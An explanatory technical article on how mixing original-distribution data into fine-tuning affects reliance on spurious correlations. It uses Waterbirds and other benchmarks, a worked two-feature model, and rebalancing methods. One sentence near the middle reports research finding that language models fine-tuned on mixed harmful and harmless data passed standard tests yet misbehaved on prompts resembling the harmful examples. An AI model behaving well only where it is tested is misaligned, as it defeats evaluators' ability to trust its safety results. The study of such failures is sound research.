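# Mixing Original-Distribution Data into Fine-Tuning to Reduce Reliance on Spurious Correlations

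## Spurious correlations, fine-tuning and what mixing means

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but not reliably elsewhere. A model that relies on one can do well in testing and then fail on cases where the pattern doesn't hold. The problem often arises in *fine-tuning*, where developers take a model trained on a large, varied body of data and train it further on a small or specialised dataset (the *narrow set*). One proposed defence is *mixing*, in which the model also trains during fine-tuning on samples from its earlier, broader training data or from a stand-in for that data (the *original distribution*).

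### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research uses datasets that contain a spurious pattern by design. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built one of the standard ones, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted each onto a new background, and set the task of telling waterbirds (gulls, puffins, mallards and so on) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, list the number of training images for each combination, though their appendix swaps the two kinds of bird. With the labels put right, the counts are:

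| Bird | Background | Training images | Label the background suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | Right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | Right |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | Wrong |

The bird is the *core feature*, which determines the label in every setting. The background is the *spurious feature*. Images with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature form a *group*, so Waterbirds has four groups. The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are *correlation-breaking examples*, because their backgrounds point to the wrong label.

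*In-distribution accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on new images drawn in the same way as the training set, with a 95% match between bird and background. *Worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. A classifier that used only the background would have 95% in-distribution accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. Accuracy on rare groups is hard to measure, so Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in their test set. To compute average accuracy, they then weighted each group by its share of the training set. The dataset also contains some wrong labels, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), so small differences between methods on it deserve some caution.

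### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to minimise its average error over the training set (strictly, its average loss, a smooth substitute for error). Each group affects that average in proportion to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so getting every one of them wrong adds only 1.2 percentage points to the model's average error. The landbirds on land, as a group, count more than sixty times as much.

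Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds. After one pass through the training images, in-distribution accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what classifying by background alone would give. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including those whose background didn't match the bird, and in-distribution accuracy had risen to 97.3%. On new images from the worst group, accuracy was still only 60.0%.

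The network had evidently fitted the training exceptions without fully learning what made them exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, attribute this to memorisation. A large network can fit every training image in more than one way. It can use the background for the 4,555 images where that works and memorise the other 240, or it can use the bird and memorise whichever birds are hard to identify. Training tends towards the solution with less to memorise, which is to use the background if exceptions are few and the background is easier to read than the bird. They proved a version of this for a linear classifier, but the theorem requires a far more lopsided dataset than Waterbirds, with the correlation holding for at least 99.95% of examples.

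### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves open

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them, usually by the same procedure of minimizing average error. Features the model learned earlier are available from the first step, and a little training may be enough to connect some of them to the new labels. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyses this in a simplified model with one coefficient per input feature. In that model, using a feature that the pretrained model did not use adds a penalty, while reusing an inherited feature adds none as long as its coefficient keeps its sign. This helps if the inherited features are the core ones. But by the same reasoning, the background would be easy to use if the pretrained model already recognizes backgrounds well.

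Changing the weights can also damage abilities that the narrow set does not exercise, which is usually called *catastrophic forgetting*. Béthune, Grangier and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting During Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, describe it as one of two difficulties with fine-tuning on limited data. The other is that the model soon overfits, learning the particular examples too closely. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure forgetting as the share of test questions that a model answers correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, corrected for lucky guesses. Across almost 30 combinations of language model and training method, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research on sequential training would suggest. Some of the new wrong answers may come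 from knowledge that the model still has but that has become harder to draw out.

Forgetting and reliance on a shortcut are different problems. A fine-tuned bird classifier could forget how to recognise aeroplanes but still judge birds by their shape, or keep all its old abilities but judge birds by the water behind them. Evidence that mixing prevents forgetting therefore does not show that it removes a shortcut.

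A narrow dataset can also leave it unclear which rule the model should learn. Lee and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Classifying by the animal and classifying by the ground both work perfectly on it. Testing on more photographs like these would not distinguish the two rules, but one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would. Lee and colleagues created the same ambiguity in Waterbirds by removing all 240 images in which the bird and background did not match. A model trained in the ordinary way then classified only 7.0% of the worst group correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

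In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with equally good in-distribution results. They retrained image, medical and language systems, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests aimed at particular weaknesses.

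They distinguish this from cases where the spurious feature improves in-distribution accuracy. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, perhaps on evidence that the photograph does not show. A classifier that uses the ink will be more accurate on such photographs, but of no use on a lesion that no doctor has examined yet. A defence that makes the model drop the shortcut need not reduce in-distribution accuracy if the data fit both rules equally well. If the shortcut carries extra information, dropping it reduces accuracy on the narrow task by an amount that depends on how informative each feature is.

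The spurious feature in a language-model dataset can be harder to see than a lake in the background of an image. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces it to curation. Whoever chooses the data determines both the skill that the examples teach and the incidental traits that they share, such as the persona of an educator. According to the paper, fine-tuning treats the skill and the traits as one signal, so the model shifts towards the shared persona on every prompt, including prompts on topics that the dataset never covered.

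### What people mean by mixing

The most direct form of mixing adds labelled examples of the same task from a wider population. For Waterbirds, that would mean more photographs of birds, labelled by kind, taken wherever the birds were. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) includes such an experiment on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models were fine-tuned on a mix of questions that contain misleading cues and questions drawn at random from the same source benchmarks.

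With language models, mixing more often means adding general data from a different task, also called *replay*. For example, a model learning mathematics is still trained on ordinary web text. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, note that replay is usually meant to prevent forgetting, but they found that it can also help with the new task. They define the replay fraction as the share of fine-tuning steps that use general data. The broader term *mix fraction* covers a share of either steps or examples, and applies to any added data from the original distribution. At a mix fraction of one half, a model needs twice as many steps to get through the same amount of narrow data. The original data is often unavailable. The developer of Llama 3.1 has not released the model's pretraining data, so when Kotha and Liang taught it Basque, they replayed a public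 text collection instead.

Replay can have other effects that are easy to mistake for the removal of a shortcut. Narrow fine-tuning leaves detectable traces of its subject in a model's internal activity, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated web text weakens them. For a narrow set of 40,000 samples, adding a tenth as much web text (a mix fraction of about 9%) was enough to reduce the traces significantly. But a model with weaker traces may still use the wrong feature on the narrow task.

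Other methods blend *internal representations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input on the way to its answer. For example, developers might average the representation of a waterbird on a lake with that of a waterbird in a forest, then train the network's later layers on the result. This produces points between existing examples but adds no new photographs, so if the narrow set has no waterbirds in forests, someone still has to find them.

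### When wider data can help

Mixing in wider data is meant to help by adding cases where the shortcut fails. A large enough collection of bird photographs, for example, will include ducks on lawns and sparrows on piers. These pictures raise the training error of a model that relies on the background, so minimising the average error over the mixture should push the model to rely on the bird instead.

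For that to happen, the added data must break the correlation, and broad data does not always do so. Suppose the background gives the right label for 95% of the narrow set, and developers add an equal number of photographs in which bird and background are unrelated. The background is then right for 72.5% of the mixture. If the added photographs also tend to show ducks on ponds, the figure may stay at 95% however many the developers add. General web text contains no labelled birds, so it cannot break the correlation directly. It could help only in other ways, for instance by preserving pretrained features that describe the bird.

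A few exceptions may also not be enough. Waterbirds contains 240, and ordinary fine-tuning still leaves accuracy on the worst group at 60.0%. Lee and colleagues also tried adding labelled images from the rare groups back into their stripped version of the dataset. Their method trains two classifiers that agree on the narrow set and disagree on unlabelled new images, then uses labels only to choose between them. With four labels, it did better than ordinary training with 128 of the added images. How much the same exceptions help evidently depends heavily on how the training procedure uses them.

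The other condition is that the model can't treat the two datasets separately. Suppose the narrow set has no exceptions, and its images carry a faint trace of processing that the added images lack. Then a model can fit the entire mixture by using the background when the trace is present and the bird when it is absent. It would classify the added images correctly but keep the shortcut for the kind of image it was fine-tuned to handle. A *dataset marker* is anything in an input that reveals which dataset the input came from.

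Even collections that look alike commonly contain markers that reveal which one an example came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large web image collections a picture came from. It was right for 84.7% of new pictures, where chance would give 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, and human experts averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew several sham datasets from a single collection. With these, the task soon became impossible, which suggests that the networks had found real differences between the collections.

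Those differences can be unrelated to what the pictures show. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) traces much of the effect to image resolution. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing them all to a common size leaves slight traces of that difference. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by visual content, without using dataset labels, the groups matched the collections little better than chance. This suggests that the collections have similar content, but the resizing traces are still a problem for mixing, because they can serve as a marker just as well as a difference in subject, and a person checking the data would probably miss them.

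A network trained to name datasets shows only that a marker exists, and a model fine-tuned on birds might ignore it. But networks seem to learn this information even when they aren't trained to name datasets. Liu and He also froze a network that had learned from the combined images without any dataset labels and trained a single linear layer on top, which named the source correctly 78% of the time. To find out whether a fine-tuned model uses such a marker, developers have to test it on examples that look like the narrow set but break the correlation, because a model that relies on the marker could still do well on the added data.

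## A two-feature classifier worked through with numbers

In a model with only two features, it is possible to calculate exactly how much mixing helps and what it costs. The example below is an illustration, not a published result, but Sagawa and colleagues used a close relative of it in their 2020 work on memorisation, with 100 core features and 100 spurious ones. In terms of birds, the set-up is:

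- The label *y* is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with equal chance.
- The core feature *z* is a noisy measurement of the bird, such as a score for how much its shape resembles a waterbird's. It follows a normal distribution with mean *y* and variance 1.
- The spurious attribute *a* is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. It equals *y* with probability *p*. Among birds of the same kind, it has no connection with *z*.

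### The best rule and its accuracy

The most accurate way to classify a bird is to compare how likely its *z* and *a* would be under each label. Waterbirds have scores centred on +1 and landbirds on −1, and the ratio of the two normal densities at *z* works out as e^(2*z*). The background multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*) in favour of the label that it matches. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

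log-odds of a waterbird = 2*z* + *aL*, where *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The best rule classifies each bird by the sign of this sum. *L* is the weight on the background, which is zero at *p* = 0.5 and 2.94 at *p* = 0.95. At the higher weight, a bird on water counts as a waterbird unless its score is below −1.47, so the rule misclassifies a landbird on water with the average landbird score of −1. Logistic regression, the standard linear method for two-way classification, would approach the same rule given enough data.

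If the background matches the label, the rule is right whenever *yz* is above −*L*/2. Since *yz* is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the accuracy is Φ(1 + *L*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If the background does not match, the accuracy is Φ(1 − *L*/2). Waterbirds and landbirds are symmetrical here, so these two accuracies cover all four groups.

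### Adding data without the correlation

Suppose the narrow set has 1,000 examples with *p* = 0.95, and developers add examples from an original distribution with *p* = 0.5, where the background is unrelated to the bird. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* makes a similar assumption for language models. It treats a link between a task and an incidental trait as spurious if the two are independent in the broad pretraining data.

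If an input contains no information about which dataset it came from, the best rule for the mixture depends only on the pooled *p*, the share of examples in the mixture whose background matches the label. In-distribution accuracy in the table still refers to the narrow set, not the mixture.

| Original examples added | Pooled *p* | Accuracy where background matches | Accuracy where it does not (worst group) | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on the original distribution |
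|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 99% | 32% | 96% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.725 | 93% | 70% | 92% | 81% |
| 9,000 | 0.545 | 86% | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The first 1,000 original examples raise worst-group accuracy by 38 points and lower in-distribution accuracy by 4. The next 8,000 raise worst-group accuracy by another 12 points and lower in-distribution accuracy by 6. The trade-off is best at the start, where about 180 original examples, a mix fraction of 15%, raise worst-group accuracy from 32% to 50% and lower in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6 points. The drop is small because the rule starts at the peak of in-distribution accuracy, where the curve is flat, so small changes to the background's weight have almost no effect on it.

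Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues show an effect in the same direction. A larger share of examples with matching backgrounds raised worst-group error for both small and large models, even though the training procedure already gave extra weight to the rare groups.

### Why the narrow task loses accuracy

The formula assumes that training finds the best rule exactly, so a shortage of data cannot explain the loss of in-distribution accuracy in the table. At *p* = 0.95, that rule is the most accurate one possible for examples like the narrow set, so any rule that gives the background less weight must do worse on them. Accuracy on these examples is 95% using the background alone, 84% using the core feature alone, and 96% using both, so adding the core feature to the background improves accuracy by only one percentage point.

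The important assumption is that *z* is noisy, so the background can add information. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this in its definition of a spurious feature, which during training carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, and in deployment carries none. The background adds less when the core feature is clearer. If the standard deviation of *z* were 0.5 instead of 1, the best rule would get 99.2% of narrow examples right and a rule that ignored the background would get 97.7%, a difference of 1.5 points instead of 12.

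Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a linear model in which the target depends on the core features plus random noise, so spurious features such as the background add no information once the core features are known. They prove that ordinary regression then learns, on average, no reliance on the spurious features. But a trade-off returns with *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that often improves accuracy when data is limited. Under some conditions on the data, the penalty that minimises in-distribution error falls in a range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and still rising with the penalty. So there are at least two possible reasons for the loss. More data should help with the one Bombari and Mondelli describe, because it reduces the need for a penalty, but it can't help with the one in the table.

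It is hard to measure in advance how much a spurious feature adds. In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) propose using *unique information*, the information about the label that is in the spurious feature but not in the core one. On Waterbirds, the background had more unique information than the bird, and reweighting the data drastically reduced the background's unique information. When they mixed the backgrounds to varying degrees, worst-group accuracy rose as unique information fell.

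In the two-feature model, however, this measure reaches zero too soon. By their theorem, it is zero whenever the core feature alone is enough to imitate the spurious attribute. The sign of *z* matches the label 84% of the time, so flipping it at random with the right probability can imitate any background that matches less often. In the mixture with a pooled *p* of 0.725, the backgrounds therefore have no unique information. The best rule still uses them because they are a second, independent reading of the label, and worst-group accuracy is 70% instead of 84%.

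### Where real training departs from the formula

Networks may rely on a shortcut more than the best rule would, because they tend to learn simple features first. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show that, in a simplified model of wide networks, the spurious feature dominates early training if its strength, multiplied by 2*p* − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature. They do not strictly define "strength", but mixing lowers 2*p* − 1, which makes this condition harder to meet. The factor is 0.90, 0.45 and 0.09 for the three mixtures in the table. To dominate early training, the background would have to be just over 1.1 times as strong as the bird on the narrow set alone, 2.2 times with 1,000 added examples, and 11 times with 9,000. At *p* = 0.5 the factor is zero, so the background could not dominate early training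 at any strength.

A network can also rely on a shortcut that adds no information beyond the true features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a small network trained on inputs made of many binary values. Whether the first two values differ fully determines the label, but a third value also matches the label in most examples. They prove that if mismatches are rare enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third value matches the label and 0% on the rest as the inputs get longer. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

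Their theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero. They have only preliminary evidence for a fixed share, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but never unlearns the shortcut. This is mildly encouraging for mixing, since adding 1,000 original examples raises the share of exceptions from 5% to 27.5%. The evidence also suggests that a short fine-tuning run could end with worst-group accuracy well below the figures in the table.

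Small narrow sets can also make a feature look more reliable than it is. In a set of 20 examples with *p* = 0.95, there is a 36% chance of no exceptions, and the background then looks perfectly reliable. Even features with no link to the label can look reliable by accident. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates that an irrelevant yes-or-no feature takes the same value in all *n* examples of the rarer class with probability 2^(1 − *n*). For ten examples that is 1 in 512, so about two in a thousand irrelevant features would do this. Examples from the other class can expose such accidents, and original data could too.

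For this reason, a little original data may improve even the narrow task. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues show this with a different Gaussian model in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). Their "target" distribution corresponds to the narrow set, and both classes are shifted by the same amount in the added data. Some added data makes the estimated class boundary less erratic, which lowers target error. Too much moves the boundary to the wrong place, and error rises again. In one setting, the best number of added examples was 28. They saw the same pattern when they trained image networks to tell birds from cats and added heavily rotated pictures, though it weakened or disappeared as the number of target examples grew. The table leaves out this benefit because it starts from 1,000 narrow examples and assumes perfect estimation. Xue, Payani and colleagues also found, in *Few-shot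 Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023), that the best mixing weight in such cases depends on the size of the shift, the noise and the number of examples.

The normal distribution is also a convenient assumption, because it makes extreme values very rare. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues study linear classifiers on data where extreme values are more common. They find that these values strongly affect worst-group accuracy, and that discarding examples until the groups are equal in size improves it. For such data, the pooled *p* alone would not be enough to predict the result.

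### If the original data has the same correlation

The remaining calculations use the ideal rule again and change one assumption at a time. If the background also matches the label 95% of the time in the original data, adding any amount of that data leaves worst-group accuracy at 32%.

If the spurious correlation is also present in the original data, even in weaker form, it limits the benefit of adding that data. With *p* = 0.8 in the original data, 9,000 added examples raise worst-group accuracy to 60%, and no amount can raise it above 62%. Only 1,000 examples with *p* = 0.5 would raise it to 70%. In this model, it is therefore worth measuring the correlation in the original data before collecting more of it.

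### If the added data favours exceptions

Developers might instead look for pictures in which the background doesn't match the bird, such as ducks on lawns and sparrows on piers. Adding 900 of these brings the pooled *p* to exactly 0.5, which adding 9,000 unselected pictures does not quite do.

But the developers can overshoot. Suppose they add 9,000 examples with *p* = 0.2. The pooled *p* is now 0.275 and the background's weight is −0.97, so water counts as evidence for a landbird. Accuracy on the exceptions rises to 93%, but accuracy on ordinary birds in ordinary places falls to 70%. Since these cases make up 95% of the narrow task, in-distribution accuracy falls to 71%, well below the 84% that the core feature would achieve alone.

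A similar Gaussian model in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) shows why one rule can't suit both subgroups. The best rule for the subgroup where the cue misleads gives the cue a negative weight, equal in size to the positive weight that suits the other subgroup. Each subgroup could have the same low error under its own rule. Results in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* show some sign of this conflict in practice. With a larger share of misleading questions in the fine-tuning set, two vision-language models became more accurate on those questions and less accurate on ordinary ones.

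### If a dataset marker is visible

So far the classifier has been unable to tell the two datasets apart. If each input carries a clear dataset marker, the best rule gives the background a weight of 2.94 for inputs that resemble the narrow set and zero for inputs that resemble the original data. Worst-group accuracy on inputs that resemble the narrow set is then 32%, the same as with no original data mixed in, and in-distribution accuracy returns to 96%.

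The mixed model scores 84% on fresh examples from the original distribution, compared with 66% for a model trained on the narrow set alone, and keeps its full accuracy on the narrow task.

Even an imperfect marker can lower worst-group accuracy. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 examples and a marker identifies the right dataset 85% of the time. The best rule then gives the background a weight of 2.02 on inputs the marker identifies as narrow and 0.27 on the rest. Worst-group accuracy on narrow data is 54%, compared with 70% with no marker and 32% with a perfect one.

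Similarly, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that language models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples could pass standard tests and still misbehave on prompts that resembled the harmful examples.

### If label rates differ between the datasets

A marker does more harm if the datasets contain different proportions of each label. Suppose half the narrow examples are waterbirds but only 10% of the original ones are. The best rule then subtracts 2.20 from the log-odds of a waterbird whenever an input looks like original data. On those inputs, it classifies 46% of waterbirds and 98% of landbirds correctly. The marker has become a second spurious feature. Combining the datasets created this correlation, since the marker has only one value within each dataset.

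Combining datasets can even create a correlation between bird and background that neither dataset has. For example, a dataset from a lake district might have 90% waterbirds and 90% water backgrounds, with bird and background independent. A second dataset, from a dry region, might have 10% of each, also independent. In an equal mixture of the two, the background matches the bird 82% of the time. The best rule for the mixture gives the background a weight of 1.52, and worst-group accuracy is 60%. The correlation would disappear if both datasets had the same proportion of waterbirds.

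Xing, Luo and colleagues prove a general version in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025). They show that pooling datasets can make factors correlated even if they are independent within each dataset. The correlation is strongest when each dataset has little variety and the datasets do not overlap. They then tested the idea on a real robot arm by fine-tuning π0, a pretrained control model, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they paired one set's instruction with the other set's camera position, the robot often followed the camera position and ignored the instruction. It succeeded in only 20% of these trials.

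Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, raised success to 75%, and the shortcut disappeared. The added data connected the two original sets because it overlapped with both. Adding variety without such overlap can reduce success. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success on new combinations fell to zero. These experiments were small, but their results fit the calculation well.

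Balancing the labels would solve the problem in the two-feature model, but it may not be enough in practice. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. Most of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to know the label. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. The detectors did much better on new prompts from familiar datasets than on datasets left out of training, and balancing the classes did not close the gap. A gap also remained for datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so differing label rates can't be the whole explanation.

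### If the added data belongs to another task

The formula doesn't apply to a mixture that includes general web text, because that text contains no labelled birds. If the model has enough capacity to handle both tasks separately, the best rule for birds is the one it would have learned from the narrow set alone, which has 32% worst-group accuracy.

In the two-feature model, general data that preserved the features describing the bird would make *z* less noisy. If the standard deviation of *z* fell from 1 to 0.5 and *p* stayed at 0.95, both accuracies would rise, worst-group from 32% to 90% and in-distribution from 96% to 99%. The correlation in the data would be as strong as before, but the model would rely on it less.

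This is the most favourable case, and it depends on which features the general data preserves. In the example, the model already identifies the background perfectly. If it did not, and the general data mainly helped it to recognise water, the classifier would put more weight on the background and worst-group accuracy would fall.

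## Rebalancing fine-tuning data on the standard worst-group benchmarks

In the two-feature model, only the proportions of the data matter. Real networks also respond to how many different exceptions they train on and how often each one recurs. Much of the evidence comes from four benchmarks on which researchers control the make-up of the fine-tuning set and measure worst-group accuracy. They mostly discard, repeat or reweight narrow examples instead of adding original data, but the aim is the same: to make the shortcut a poorer guide to the label. LaBonte and colleagues list the size of every group:

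| Benchmark | Task | Spurious feature | Rarest group | Size of rarest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Background | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 |
| CelebA | Tell whether a celebrity is blond | Gender | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 |
| CivilComments | Tell whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of a gender, religion or other identity | Toxic comments that mention none | 12,731 of 269,038 |
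| MultiNLI | Tell whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither | Negation words such as "never", which suggest a contradiction | Sentences that contain a negation and do follow | 1,521 of 206,175 |

These benchmarks remain in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests its method on all of them except MultiNLI.

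### Why extra weight on rare examples can fail

The obvious remedy for a rare group is *upweighting*, which multiplies the contribution of each of the group's examples to the training loss. For all groups to count equally on Waterbirds, each waterbird on land needs about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. In the two-feature model this would work perfectly, because it has the same effect as a pooled *p* of 0.5.

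Sagawa and colleagues tried it in 2020 with models of different sizes. On CelebA, their smallest network reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy. Networks large enough to fit every training image scored below 40%, even though their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, they trained only a classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network. A small classifier reached 73.4% on the worst group, while classifiers large enough to fit the whole training set reached at most 57.6%.

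Their explanation extends the memorisation argument from the first section:

1. A large enough model can fit every training example, including the exceptions, so its loss is close to zero in every group.
2. Multiplying a loss of almost zero by 62 changes very little, so the weights no longer favour one perfect fit over another.
3. The training procedure's own tendencies then decide which fit the model ends up with. For a linear classifier, training tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin, and it arrives at the same solution with or without upweighting.
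4. Memorising an example requires extra weight, so training favours the fit with less to memorise. If exceptions are rare enough, that is the one that uses the shortcut, because a noisy core feature leaves a fixed share of all the examples to memorise.

Discarding common examples leaves a network that relies on the core feature with fewer examples to memorise, while one that relies on the shortcut still has to memorise all the remaining exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy and 88.9% average accuracy. The best network trained on the full dataset with upweighting had almost the same average accuracy (88.7%), but its worst-group accuracy was ten points lower.

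Later research is less one-sided. According to a summary in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for robustness methods, one follow-up found resampling and reweighting both competitive on common benchmarks. LaBonte and colleagues point out that good results with repeated sampling have relied on extensive tuning with group labels, which developers may not have. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses the training of a final linear layer on unbalanced classes and finds that upweighting does better than discarding examples, because discarding leaves too few examples for the number of features. The two methods perform equally when examples are plentiful.

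### Balancing the classes of a fine-tuning set

LaBonte and colleagues examined these choices in fully fine-tuned networks, using pretrained image models for Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT for the other two benchmarks. They balanced *classes*, such as waterbirds and landbirds, and not groups, so their methods need no labels for the spurious feature. They compared three:

- *Subsetting* discards random examples from the larger class, once, until the classes are equal in size.
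- *Upsampling* keeps all the data but draws examples from the smaller class more often, so that training batches contain equal numbers of each class on average.
- *Upweighting* keeps all the data and multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

Balancing classes does not remove the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, the background matches the label for 95% of each kind of bird, so balancing leaves the overall match at 95%. In the two-feature model, class balancing would add a constant to the log-odds without changing the background's weight. Class balancing can still raise worst-group accuracy, because the hardest group often belongs to the rarer class. A model trained on few waterbirds predicts "waterbird" too rarely, which lowers accuracy most for waterbirds on land.

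The three methods behaved differently over a long training run. On CelebA and CivilComments, where the larger class outnumbers the smaller by 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1, upsampling and upweighting gave good worst-group accuracy at first, but it eventually fell to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men, whose pictures the network sees repeatedly. Stopping early seems to prevent the collapse, but it requires knowing when to stop.

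Subsetting avoids the repetition, and it worked best on CelebA, with 74.1% worst-group accuracy. It keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did harm on Waterbirds because landbirds on water, one of the rare groups, belong to the larger class. Shrinking that class to match the smaller one leaves only about 56 of the group's 184 images.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise called *mixture balancing*, which combines subsetting and upsampling without adding outside data. Developers first discard examples from the larger class until it is, for example, twice the size of the smaller one, then upsample the smaller class to make up the difference. At a ratio of 2 to 1 on Waterbirds, about 111 landbirds on water remain, and each waterbird appears only twice as often as each landbird. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for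 upsampling alone. On CivilComments, the best ratio was 3 to 1, with 77.6%. On CelebA, mixture balancing reduced the collapse but did not beat subsetting alone.

The gain on Waterbirds is small, given that the benchmark has some wrong labels and the result is an average over three runs. But discarding data does seem to matter, since sampling the full dataset at the same class ratio did worse. Choosing the ratio also doesn't necessarily require group labels, since selecting by accuracy on the worst *class* led to the same choice on all three datasets.

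Larger models did better when the balancing method suited the dataset. Across models from about 3 million to over 100 million parameters, LaBonte and colleagues found gains in worst-group accuracy of up to 12 points among models that fit the training set completely, and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse, most severely on CivilComments. This qualifies an earlier finding by Sagawa and colleagues that larger models do worse. They had trained those models on upweighted data, and they also found that larger models did better once the groups had equal numbers of examples.

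Other training choices also affect the results. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two standard algorithms for updating a network's weights, Adam and stochastic gradient descent, on all four benchmarks. Adam gave significantly better worst-group accuracy, so a difference in results between papers may be due to the optimization algorithm rather than the data.

### Retraining only the last layer

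A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by fine-tuning a network on ordinary Waterbirds and then showing it birds on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% with the backgrounds present. The network could evidently classify the birds, but the background often determined its predictions.

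Their remedy keeps the fine-tuned network and replaces only its last layer, which turns the network's features into a label. They train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group. An extended version of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports results on all four benchmarks, using held-out validation images or texts for the second stage:

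| Benchmark | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | In-distribution accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

(The CivilComments figures use 16 overlapping groups, so they are not comparable with the 77.6% above, which uses four.)

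The gains are large, and in-distribution accuracy falls by up to five points, as one would expect if the spurious features carry some extra information. Since only the last layer changed, much of the reliance on the shortcut must come from how that layer weighs the features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) further supports this by comparing ordinary fine-tuning with group DRO, a method that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 90.6% with group DRO. After last-layer retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Group DRO had apparently improved the weighting of the features rather than the features themselves, and results on the other datasets were similar.

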